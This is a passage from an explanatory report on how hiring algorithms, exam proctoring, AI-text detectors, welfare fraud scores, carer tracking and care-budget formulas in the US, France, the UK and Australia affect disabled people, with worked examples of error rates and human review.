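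Employment gaps became an issue through another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. In March 2026 Lin dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim but allowed time to correct it. The revised complaint argued that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", quoted by Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

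On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the revised claim. According to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal, Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". It also said that it tests its products rigorously and that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

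Workday had argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add the new allegations. It had not disputed that they would amount to discrimination if true, as lawyers pointed out on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. So in June Lin decided only that the claim could go forward. She didn't find that Workday's software penalises gaps, and the complaint mostly describes what hiring algorithms can do.

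Workday's reply doesn't fully answer the claim either. Software that has no data on a disability can still disadvantage disabled people through a proxy, as in the example of the 1,000 hypothetical applicants. Work history reflects both qualifications and illness. But if a feature compares only the skills on a CV with those in the job advertisement, a gap in employment might not affect the score. Evidence from inside the company could settle this, but the public has only Workday's word that its bias tests went well. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the testing data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

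On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of large classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. The company says the plaintiffs are challenging three different features, two companies built them on different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It also compares the 112 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations that had switched on one of the features with nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from both groups.

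This comparison is a fair reply to anyone who blames an algorithm for every rejection, but it is weak evidence that the software has no effect. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If software halved a disabled applicant's chances, their rejection rate would rise from about 92% to 96%, and someone who had applied for a few dozen jobs would hardly notice.

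Mobley's record is similarly hard to interpret. If each of 100 applications independently had a 7.6% chance of an offer, the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 2,700. If each had a 2% chance, it would be about 13%. A long run of rejections is a good reason to investigate, but establishing discrimination requires comparing groups of similar applicants.

Lin will hear arguments about the classes on 9 March 2027. The decision matters especially for disabled applicants, who are difficult to treat as one group. Depression might lower a personality score and chemotherapy might leave a gap in a work history, so the same software can disadvantage two people through different features. Workday similarly argues that the court would have to examine each job separately.

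### The employers' case for structured tests

Employers can reasonably answer that the people who would usually make these decisions without a test are flawed too. In the field experiment that Trewin cites, employers responded less often to applications that mentioned a disability, even without an algorithm. Glazko and colleagues describe a well-known American experiment in which CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with typically Black names. An interviewer who rejects a candidate for a weak handshake may also never record the reason.

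Interviews seem to predict job performance better when they are structured, meaning that every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer marks the answers on a fixed scale. Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). They estimated a correlation of 0.42 between structured interview scores and job performance, the highest of the methods they compared, against 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Even a correlation of 0.42 explains only about 18% of the variation in performance between workers.

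Software also makes bias easier to find and correct. A recruiter can't be expected to judge the same two CVs afresh ten times, and rewriting a recruiter's instructions wouldn't usually change their judgement as much as it changed GPT-4's ranking of the Deaf candidate. Glazko and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that used data on 400,000 people to examine an interactive hiring test. It compared candidates who had used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who hadn't, and found that the developers' methods for reducing unequal outcomes worked.

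This is the best evidence on the employers' side, and it comes from a system in real use. It covers applicants who asked for an accommodation for one of three conditions for which the test offered one. Applicants who didn't disclose their dyslexia, or who had a condition the designers hadn't planned for, would have counted in the comparison group. The success therefore supports testing and adjusting a particular product, but it can't be extended to a product whose maker publishes no results.

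Research on structured interviews gives only limited support for automating them. Their benefit comes from asking every candidate relevant questions and marking the answers consistently, and a person can do both. The research does not support scoring gaze or tone of voice. An automated interview can follow the same structure, but it loses this benefit if some candidates can't hear the questions or the software transcribes their answers incorrectly.

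Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, as Workday does. This protects applicants only if that person is willing to overrule the software. Glazko and colleagues cite research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI still tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent. A recruiter with 300 applications may never open the ones at the bottom of the list.

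An employer hiring a bookkeeper can more simply give every applicant the same set of accounts to reconcile, let them use their own equipment and take breaks, and mark the result. Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.33 between work samples like this and job performance, lower than for structured interviews but well above that for unstructured ones. Nadia could do the task in a good week, and nobody would need to guess at her character from her swollen hands or her eight months off work.

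## Reading dishonesty from behaviour in exams, benefits and home care

Cheats try to hide what they do, so software that looks for cheating has to rely on indirect signs. Most honest people taking an online exam sit still, look at the screen and keep quiet. The software treats this as normal and flags people who look away, fidget or talk. A hiring test that misjudges a disabled applicant gives them a low score, but the same kind of mistake in an exam or a benefits office can lead to an accusation.

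Suppose 1,000 people take an exam. Of these, 20 cheat, 80 are honest and have tics, ADHD or low vision, and 900 are honest and have none of these conditions.

| Group | People | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Honest, with tics, ADHD or low vision | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 101 | 10.1% |

Candidates with those conditions make up 8% of the total but receive about 40% of the flags. The software catches four in five cheats, but only 16 of its 101 flags are correct. Most are wrong because cheating is rare, as aphasia is among the callers screened for it.

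### Remote exam proctoring

Programs such as Honorlock and Proctorio record a candidate's face, voice and screen, and flag events for an instructor to review. Shea Swauger, a librarian in Denver, argues in Healthy Debate (2021) that the default settings treat bodies and behaviour outside an able-bodied, neurotypical ideal "as a threat to academic integrity". Swauger expects the software to flag people who can't sit for long, often need the toilet or take medication during an exam. Truthout's *Surveillance Tech Is Wrongly Accusing Disabled Students of Cheating on Tests* describes the same problem for students with ADHD who look away from the screen.

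Standard exam rules can also forbid accommodations a university has already approved. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock* guidance warns that bans on headphones and other software may conflict with using a screen reader, and that bans on talking may conflict with reading questions aloud. Ohio State University tells instructors that Honorlock may flag behaviour that matches an approved accommodation. If a setting directly contradicts an accommodation, the university requires another arrangement, which can mean taking the exam without Honorlock.

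Proctoring software can harm students without flagging them. One student told Healthy Debate that she avoids using her full accommodations because she fears being accused of cheating. In interviews for *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025), students with accommodations worried that the system would misrepresent them, which added to the mental effort of the exam. A student who is suppressing a tic has less attention for the questions.

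These accounts are good evidence of how the problem arises, but they don't include flag rates. According to a Center for Democracy & Technology report, covered in Government Technology's *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage*, proctoring systems flag disabled students more often. The 50% in the invented exam could still be far too high or too low for a particular product. Universities could check by comparing flag rates for students with registered accommodations and for everyone else, though this would miss students who haven't disclosed a disability.

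Universities have a stronger reason to supervise exams now that a chatbot can answer most exam questions. One alternative is to hold exams in a room with a human invigilator, but some disabled students take exams at home because travelling is difficult.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Some universities check coursework with software that estimates whether AI wrote it. Early detectors relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so the detectors treated predictable writing as a sign of AI. Many newer detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing.

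The best-known evidence of bias concerns people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of them to AI, but they rarely made this mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the test essays, the error rate fell to about 12%.

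Disabled writers could run into the same problem. An autistic student may prefer set phrases, and someone who finds typing painful may accept whatever words their phone suggests. Bloomberg's *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (2024) describes Moira Olmsted, an autistic student in Missouri who said she writes in a formulaic way. Her teacher gave her a zero after a detector flagged her work. Olmsted got the grade changed, but the teacher warned that another flag would count as plagiarism. Bloomberg also tested two leading detectors on 500 student essays written before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly flagged 1–2%.

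Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023 after calculating that even a 1% false-positive rate would mislabel about 750 of the 75,000 papers its students had submitted in a year. The best detectors have since improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial product made almost no errors on longer passages. Their samples included news articles, reviews and CVs, but they didn't report separate results for disabled writers, so the evidence on this group still consists mostly of individual cases like Olmsted's.

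A detector can also correctly identify AI use and still wrongly suggest that a student cheated. Someone with dyslexia may have permission to tidy their spelling and grammar with AI, but the software has no information about that permission.

### The French family-benefits score

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, pays benefits to 13.8 million households each month. These benefits include the AAH, an allowance for disabled adults. Every month CNAF's software gives each household a risk score, and inspectors use the ranked list to help choose whom to check. The score estimates the risk of an overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months. Most overpayments aren't fraud, and many come from mistakes on complicated forms. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the score led to 166,000 checks in 2024, and the agency classified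 7% of them as fraud.

The model multiplies odds:

odds of a large overpayment = baseline odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

Each r corresponds to one fact about the household. A value above 1 raises the score and a value below 1 lowers it. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* lists the values for the model the agency used until January 2026, including these for the disabled adults' allowance.

| Allowance status and income period | Share of sample | Had a large overpayment | r |
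|---|---|---|---|
| Not entitled | 86.0% | 11.1% | 1 |
| Payable, quarterly income | 9.3% | 6.0% | 0.5 |
| Payable, annual income | 0.7% | 12.7% | 1.1 |
| Suspended, quarterly income | 3.5% | 13.7% | 0.9 |
| Suspended, annual income | 0.5% | 15.8% | 1.6 |

The old model therefore lowered the score of most households entitled to the allowance and raised it for about one in twelve. The labels don't establish which recipients had jobs, so the table can't show whether the model penalised disabled people for working. Other facts in a file could cancel out the lower score. Two or three recent entries for pension paperwork, a category that includes moving between the minimum income benefit and the disabled adults' allowance, had an r of 2.1, so the combined figure for someone in the largest group of recipients was 1.05 (0.5 × 2.1).

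The model introduced in January 2026 has no variable for disability benefits because CNAF found that including them didn't improve the predictions enough. One remaining variable, having a legal guardian, is relevant to some disabled people. It multiplies the odds by 0.3, which CNAF attributes to the help guardians give with declarations. This supports the view that the score often measures how hard the forms are to fill in correctly.

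Disability can still affect the score through proxies. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief from a French digital rights group and its allies, cites CNAF's study of the new model. Families receiving the allowance for a disabled child make up a larger share of the top 5% of scores than of all claimants. The brief presents this as discrimination against poor families, and its list of over-represented groups doesn't include recipients of the adults' allowance. Families with a disabled child are probably over-represented because extra benefits raise their total, and a total above €1,400 a month multiplies the odds by 1.9 or 2.9, depending on the period. If a parent gives up work to care for the child, the odds can also be multiplied by 1.3, a factor that applies to couples in which one partner has no job.

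CNAF replies that income and benefit amounts determine how much it should pay, so they are bound to predict overpayments. It also says that random selection would lead to more checks on households with no income. The agency built the model from 12,000 randomly selected files, which is a strength because a model trained on earlier suspicions would tend to repeat them.

In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including the disability group APF France handicap, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to scrap the score. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, the national rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, told the court a year later that CNAF had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more organisations then joined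 the case and that the coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026. There was no sign of a published ruling by early December. The ombudsman's April report, *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), describes the use of such algorithms as uneven but strongly encouraged.

### The British model for benefit advances

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, offers new claimants an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department released the analysis only after a freedom of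 information request.

The next analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), covers the year to March 2025. It has no figures for disability, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. The nearest substitute is a claim-form question about disabilities, illnesses and ongoing conditions. Claimants who reported one were 0.37 times as likely as others to be flagged, and their flags were 0.55 times as likely to be correct. DWP called this a good outcome because both figures are below 1.

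Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* lists reported illness among the characteristics affected by bias. The 2025 figures don't mean that the model picks on ill people, but they aren't as reassuring as DWP suggests either. Let p be the share of flags that are correct for claimants who reported no illness. Then

wrong flags per ill claimant ÷ wrong flags per other claimant = 0.37 × (1 − 0.55p) / (1 − p)

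If p is 40%, the ratio is about 0.48, so ill claimants face roughly half the risk of a wrong flag that other claimants face. Their risk would be higher only if p were above about 79%. But with p at 40%, 78% of the flags on ill claimants are wrong, compared with 60% for everyone else, so an official has more reason to doubt a flag when the claimant is ill.

Older claimants have a stronger complaint. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were 0.58 times as likely to be correct, so they must have been wrongly flagged more than 2.8 times as often. Disability is more common at these ages, but DWP acknowledges it couldn't examine how characteristics combine.

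"Correct" here means that an official refused the advance. If an official refuses someone who was too ill to supply evidence in time, the analysis may count the refusal as detected fraud.

DWP promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. In April, Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model was still in use and still controversial. In July, the department wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness, and Parliament published the letter in September.

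The department argues that it has a duty to protect public money and that the alternatives, checking nobody or demanding full evidence from everyone before paying, are worse. Checking everyone would slow down 1.4 million advances a year and be hard on disabled claimants, many of whom struggle with paperwork. The department says the model finds fraud about three times as efficiently as random selection. However, DWP's estimate of what fraud and error on advances cost that year is very uncertain, ranging from nothing to £60 million.

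### Tracking home carers

Electronic visit verification records when a paid carer starts and finishes helping someone at home, and often where. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires states to use it for personal care and home health services under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The system monitors the carer, but a record of the carer's location usually also shows where the disabled person is.

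Electronic visit verification systems treat care at home as the norm. The Mighty (2019) reports that some of them flag a visit for further scrutiny if the carer clocks in anywhere else. DREDF pointed out in 2018 that people who direct their own care may need it at school or at work. Carr's *The Real Story Behind Electronic Visit Verification* describes states that draw a boundary around the home and treat a carer's phone outside it as an exception. These exceptions often delay pay, so a carer may be paid late because the disabled person they support went out for the day. Rooted in Rights' *Electronic Visit Verification* quotes the response of Dennis Borel, of the Texas Coalition of People with Disabilities: "What am I, a felon? Put an ankle bracelet on me."

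Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification* draws on interviews with advocates and with twenty workers and service recipients across the United States. She found that tracking weakens the support disabled people depend on and creates extra unpaid work for both workers and recipients. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the unpaid work is a plausible reason for carers to leave a job that already pays badly.

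Minnesota extended the tracking to more Medicaid services in July 2026 to "improve program integrity", according to Punelli's *Electronic Visit Verification* (2026). Virginia has required it since 1 October 2026 even of carers who live with the person they help. Under the rules in Virginia DMAS's *Electronic Visit Verification*, a mother whom Medicaid pays to care for her adult son must clock in and out in her own home. If she uses the mobile app with GPS off, the shift counts as non-compliant.

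The state has a legitimate interest in knowing that the visits it pays for took place. A record can also help a disabled person whose carer didn't turn up, or a carer falsely accused of missing a shift. These purposes mostly require a time and a confirmation from the person receiving care. Virginia also accepts clocking in through an automated phone line, so continuous location data doesn't seem essential.

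### Whether human review corrects the flags

Agencies and universities usually answer complaints about wrong flags by saying that a person makes the decision. Suppose that in the invented exam an instructor watches all 101 flagged recordings, confirms every cheat and clears 90% of the honest candidates. The instructor still wrongly accuses four of the 80 candidates with tics, ADHD or low vision (5%) and four or five of the other 900 (0.5%). Review reduces the number of wrong accusations, but the first group's rate is still ten times as high. To remove the difference, the instructor would have to clear 99% of the honest candidates in the first group, which would probably require knowing about their conditions.

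This example also assumes an independent reviewer. A CNAF-commissioned study quoted by La Quadrature du Net found that inspectors tend to presume fraud when a household is selected. An agency employee described some colleagues' reasoning as "if I'm here, there's something, so I have to find it". CNAF answers that inspectors consider other information and can depart from the ranking. Its figures partly support this, since 37% of households scoring between 0.9 and 1 had no check within twelve months. But its ethics committee heard in November 2025 that inspectors check almost every file in the top 1%.

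DWP has a better design. Its officials receive a mix of flagged and randomly selected requests, without seeing the risk rating or knowing whether the model made the referral. This removes the most obvious source of bias in favour of the flag. Officials may still misjudge disabled claimants for other reasons, and the analysis can't detect those mistakes because it uses the officials' decisions to measure accuracy.

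A person can also cause the error. Courtney Bergan, who has post-traumatic stress disorder, low vision and Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, had approval for breaks during the American law school entrance exam. Government Technology reports that a remote proctor told her she couldn't use the toilet and had to stay on camera while taking her medication. A better camera or classifier wouldn't have solved this, because the proctor needed to know about the accommodation and have the authority to honour it.

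Some of the harm also comes before any review can help. A flagged British claimant who is honest typically waits one extra day for the advance, which DWP considers minimal, though it may not feel minimal to someone who has run out of money. A French inspector can visit a claimant's home and question the neighbours. A carer whose visit triggers an exception may have to wait for their pay even if the reviewer approves it.

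Preventing reporting errors may work better than reviewing the flags they trigger. France now pre-fills income declarations for two of its main benefits with data from employers and public bodies. A year after the change, claimants accepted 96% of the declarations without asking for corrections, according to CNAF (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many overpayments the change prevented, and some accepted declarations could contain mistakes that nobody noticed. But pre-filling probably spares many people an honest mistake that would have raised their risk score, without requiring them to disclose a disability.

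## Turning care needs into hours and budgets

Several American states rely largely on formulas to decide how many hours of care to pay for, and Australia plans to do the same from 2027. These formulas affect how often a disabled person can wash, eat a hot meal or leave the house.

### From an interview to a number of hours

The process usually starts with an interview in which an assessor asks how much help the person needs with everyday activities and scores each answer on a fixed scale. Software combines the scores into a total that determines the person's level, and a table converts that level into hours of care or an amount of money.

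Suppose an assessment covers 20 activities, such as dressing, cooking and getting out of bed. The assessor scores each from 0 (no help) to 5 (complete help), so the total ranges from 0 to 100.

| Total score | Hours of care a week |
|---|---|
| 20–39 | 10 |
| 40–59 | 20 |
| 60–79 | 35 |
| 80–100 | 50 |

Someone who scores 59 gets 20 hours a week, and someone who scores 60 gets 35, though their lives may be almost identical. The difference is just over two hours a day. A man on the boundary loses those hours if the assessor gives him a 3 for dressing when he should have had a 4. A woman whose condition fluctuates, as Nadia's does, could lose them because the assessor came in a good week.

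Assessors also disagree with each other. Suppose different assessors' scores for the same person have a standard deviation of three points. Someone whose correct score is 60 would fall below the boundary about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for a correct score of 62 and 3% for 65. The table assigns the same result to everyone with the same score, but near a boundary, which side a person falls on depends heavily on who did the interview.

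An agency can remove the cliff by raising hours steadily with the score. If hours rose from 20 at a score of 50 to 35 at a score of 70, each point would add 45 minutes, and a small mistake by the assessor would take away far fewer hours. Levels remain popular partly because officials can explain them and predict their cost.

Even with a steady rise, designers who set the hours for a level at the average need can leave many people short. If needs within the level range from 25 to 45 hours and average 35, giving everyone 35 hours will be about right for the budget as a whole but too little for those who need more. Designers also tend to measure need by the care people received in the past. Past care is a stand-in for need, as diagnosis codes are for disability, and using it carries forward any past shortage.

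### Arkansas and the Resource Utilization Groups

Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person receiving Medicaid home care in Arkansas and recommended hours using her own judgement. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services kept the visits but began using software to set the hours. The software used Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), a classification that sorts people by how much care similar people use.

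Researchers originally developed RUGs to help set payments to nursing homes, where averages make more sense. Suppose each person's needs typically differ from their group's average by 8 hours a week. For a home with 100 residents from that group, the group average would typically be off by only about 0.8 hours per resident (8 ÷ √100), because residents who need less offset those who need more. For one person living at home, the typical error is still 8 hours.

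Many people's hours fell sharply. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, challenged the new method with several other recipients. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas represented them. The group had lost about 43% of their hours on average, and they described going without food, staying in soiled clothes and missing exercises. Other people in the programme gained hours under the new method.

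The recipients sued in federal and state court. In 2016, the federal judge found that the state's letters did not adequately explain the cuts. The litigation also exposed coding errors. According to Lecher, the company that supplied the software had used a version that didn't account for diabetes problems and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. De Liban also described an assessment that recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated.

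The state case was decided on procedural grounds. Arkansas law requires agencies to give the public proper notice of a new rule and a chance to comment, but the department's notice did not make clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the method in 2017. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using it because of the inadequate notice, and he then blocked an emergency rule meant to bring it back.

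Returning to the old system wasn't simple either. The federal government pays for most of Arkansas's Medicaid programme and has to approve how it works. According to state officials, it held that nurses could not set hours at their own discretion alone. Arkansas later adopted a different assessment with time standards for each task.

Griffen's order protected the public's right to comment on the rule, but it did not find the formula unfair. With proper notice, the state could have adopted the same method. The coding errors give stronger grounds for criticizing the system's design. A nurse who saw a man with severe cerebral palsy lose hours for no apparent reason could once have corrected the figure, but under the new method she could only pass on the result.

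### Idaho's budget tool

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court in Idaho examined whether the state's formula for setting Medicaid budgets worked. The ACLU of Idaho brought the case in 2012 for adults with developmental disabilities after the state reduced their budgets. The statistical formula, known as the budget tool, turned each person's assessment into a spending limit. The state at first refused to reveal how it worked, claiming it was a trade secret.

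Once the plaintiffs' experts could examine the tool, they found serious flaws. Its developers had built it from records of past spending but, according to the ACLU, had thrown out about two-thirds of them because of data errors and entries that made no sense. Discarding records can bias a formula as well as weaken it. If people with complicated care have messier records, the resulting formula will fit people with simpler care better.

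In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that Idaho's budget tool was so unreliable that using it violated the participants' constitutional right to due process. Idaho later agreed in a settlement to develop a replacement. The ruling is more useful to other disabled people than the Arkansas order because Idaho could not have made the tool lawful by giving better public notice. The ruling depended on access to the formula, which participants had to sue the state to obtain.

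### Australia's abandoned assessments

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), created in 2013, gives about 750,000 disabled people individual budgets for support. The agency that runs it, the NDIA, has tried before to standardise how it sets these budgets. In 2020 the government announced "independent assessments", in which contractors would use standard questionnaires to score the abilities of people they didn't know. Opponents called the plan "robo-planning".

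The choice of contractors added to the distrust. SBS's *Senators question awarding of NDIS contracts as controversial independent assessment reforms loom* reports that senators questioned a contract for a company controlled by the agency's former head. His successor rejected the allegation of impropriety as an "unfounded slur". In July 2021 state and territory ministers refused to support the assessments, and the federal government dropped them.

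Georgia van Toorn and Jackie Leach Scully's *Unveiling Algorithmic Power* (2023) draws on interviews with people who had experience of the scheme. The interviewees worried that standard scores would displace what disabled people know about their own needs, a concern close to epistemic injustice. They also expected an algorithm's decisions to be hard to understand or challenge. The interviews can explain why people distrusted the plan, but they can't show how often it would have set a budget too low.

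### From a conversation to an Australian budget

The new plan comes from a 2023 review of the scheme, which recommended a more consistent assessment, and from changes Parliament made to the law in 2024. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, sets out the steps:

1. A trained NDIA assessor holds a guided conversation covering 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care, communication and mental health. These divide into 54 smaller topics, and the assessor records how often the person needs support and how much. The questions come from a modified version 6 of I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs.
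2. A questionnaire covers the person's circumstances, including where they live, their work or education and any help they get from family.
3. Some people have one or more of 23 targeted assessments. Eight of these cover health needs such as epilepsy or wound care, 12 cover equipment, two cover housing and one covers behaviour. Most depend on a report from a health professional.
4. Rules convert all this information into the kinds of support the person needs, using 18 categories. Eight are "flexible", so the person can move money between them. The other ten are "stated", which means the money is only for that purpose.
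5. Further rules set an amount for each category and adjust it, for example upwards for someone in a remote place or downwards for someone whose family provides care.
6. An NDIA official called a delegate reviews the result and approves the plan.

The department's fact sheet *New framework planning* describes five ways of setting the amounts. Some categories mix methods, and the examples below follow each category's main method.

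| Method | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | Hours of support needed × hourly price | Help at home, nursing |
| Relative estimate | The assessment gives a level of need, which corresponds to an amount | Community support, therapy, support coordination |
| Quote or benchmark | An approved quote or a standard price | Home modifications, assistance animals |
| Policy decision | Officials fix the amounts in advance | Behaviour support, private transport |
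| Single amount | Everyone eligible gets the same | Specialised driver training, medium-term accommodation |

Relative estimates and policy decisions with several funding levels could have the same boundary problem as the invented scale. A direct estimate should produce less abrupt changes, because a small change in the assessed hours changes the funding by a small amount. The effect of crossing a boundary will depend on the gaps between levels, which the department has not published.

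The adjustment for family care could matter just as much. Suppose a woman needs 14 hours of help at home a week, which at an invented price of $70 an hour comes to $50,960 a year. If her mother reliably provides four of those hours and the rules subtract all of them, the budget falls to $36,400. The department says the reduction will depend on how frequent and durable the family's help is. Respondents to an earlier consultation argued that such help is voluntary and finite, according to the department's report *NDIS Rules* (2026).

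The agency had planned to start in mid-2026. After that consultation, the government postponed the start to April 2027, when adults will begin moving to the new method. It expects to finish moving everyone by December 2030.

### Whether staff can change a computed budget

Under the published plans, staff generally can't change the funding amount. The *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (2024), on the Federal Register of Legislation, provides that funding amounts "must be worked out" by applying the method in the rules to the assessment report. The August consultation paper cites the same section as the basis for its budget method, and proposes a default amount for community support instead of one a delegate chooses. The main exception is the plan management fee, which the paper lists as a delegate's decision.

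*NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025), a Guardian report on an internal staff briefing, quotes a director telling staff that the computed plan was "not a recommendation". The delegate could accept the assessment behind it or request a new one. Software also drafts plans under the current system, but staff can amend them.

The agency's spokesperson told Lyons that the new method "is not an automated system", because trained people will carry out the assessments. Barrett, in *AI in the NDIS*, says the agency also maintains publicly that staff, rather than software, approve plans. Both statements are compatible with the director's, since one person will conduct the interview and another will sign the plan, but neither will be able to raise a figure that looks too low.

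According to the department's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026), when someone objects, an internal reviewer or the independent Administrative Review Tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the method correctly. Either can arrange a replacement assessment, which may find higher, lower or the same needs. They can also review how the person may use the money. The tribunal has the same powers as the delegate and must apply the same rules.

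A second assessment helps if the first assessor misheard an answer or visited on a good day, but not if the assessment was accurate and the formula is a poor fit. For example, a man with a rare muscle condition might need two carers to turn him every night, under rules that assume one is enough. If the report describes his needs correctly and the delegate applies the rules correctly, a second assessment would give him the same inadequate budget. The Act requires the minister to be satisfied that the rules account for the variety of factors that affect people's needs, but challenging a national rule is much harder for one man than asking an official to look at his case.

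In Lyons's *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (2025), agency executives confirm that most people will lose the right to appeal their total funding to an outside body. People brought 7,132 new NDIS cases to the tribunal in the year to June 2025, 76% more than the year before, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of cases. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so this isn't the error rate for all plans. Still, the tribunal would have to send many wrong or disputed decisions back for reassessment, when it can currently change them itself.

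The budget rules are meant to "provide transparency" about how the agency reaches a total, according to the department's *Table of new framework planning rules* (2026). In August the department promised drafts of all eight new rules "later in 2026", once disability ministers had agreed to release them. Public comments closed on 14 October. As of early December, the department does not appear to have released a draft of the budget rules, so disabled people can't yet calculate what they would receive.

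Parliament has meanwhile widened the agency's powers. It passed another set of changes on 19 August 2026, which became law the next day (NDIS, 2026). The changes allow automated decision-making in the scheme, with protections on how the agency uses it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). Under the August paper, a delegate still approves plans, but the changes weaken the agency's assurance that a person decides.

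### The government's case for consistency

The government mainly argues that the current method is unfair. The agency has no standard way of recording what support a person needs, which the department says leads to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. Two people with similar needs can get very different budgets because different officials handled their plans. Under the new method, people with similar needs should get similar budgets.

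The NDIA also says the change will save people the time and money they now spend collecting medical evidence. This matters because individual discretion can reward people who can afford a persuasive specialist's report or know how to argue with an official. Some staff at the briefing also welcomed the prospect of more consistent decisions. The new plans should last up to five years and give people more freedom over how they spend the flexible part.

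A manager told the briefing that staff wouldn't have to consider independent medical evidence, which caused early worry. The later documents partly address this concern. Most targeted assessments will depend on reports from health professionals, and the Act requires the assessor to consider reports the agency has requested. Reports that people supply on their own initiative may carry less weight.

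A consistent method can still produce an inadequate budget. If every assessor gave the man on the boundary a score of 59, he could still be 15 hours short every week. A formula can also make cuts easier to carry out. State and federal leaders want to bring the scheme's growth down to 5–6% a year or lower, and the August law lets the government reduce funding for whole groups of supports. An official can already refuse a request, but changing one number in a formula could affect thousands of people on the same day. If the government published the formula, however, everyone could see that change, which isn't true of thousands of separate refusals.

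### Doubts about validation

The University of Melbourne and the Centre for Disability Studies developed I-CAN, and Australian disability services have used it for about 20 years. This is reasonable evidence that it can help professionals describe a person's support needs, but much weaker evidence that a modified version, followed by new budget rules, will produce budgets large enough to meet those needs.

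Critics doubt both the tool and the budget calculation. Disability journalist Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports that the tool has not been through validation or approval by Australia's medical regulator. A budgeting tool may not need a medical regulator's approval, but the missing validation matters either way. Amaze (2026), an Australian autism organisation, objected in March that nobody had tested the tool's validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people, and that the government had published very little about the budget calculation.

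The department received 1,518 responses to its consultation early in the year. Respondents worried that an assessment on a good day would understate a fluctuating condition and that people who mask their disability would appear to need less help. Masking is a particular problem in interviews, because someone who has spent years learning to look fine may do so in front of an assessor. Respondents suggested holding several sessions and accepting diaries or videos as evidence, which would help with both problems.

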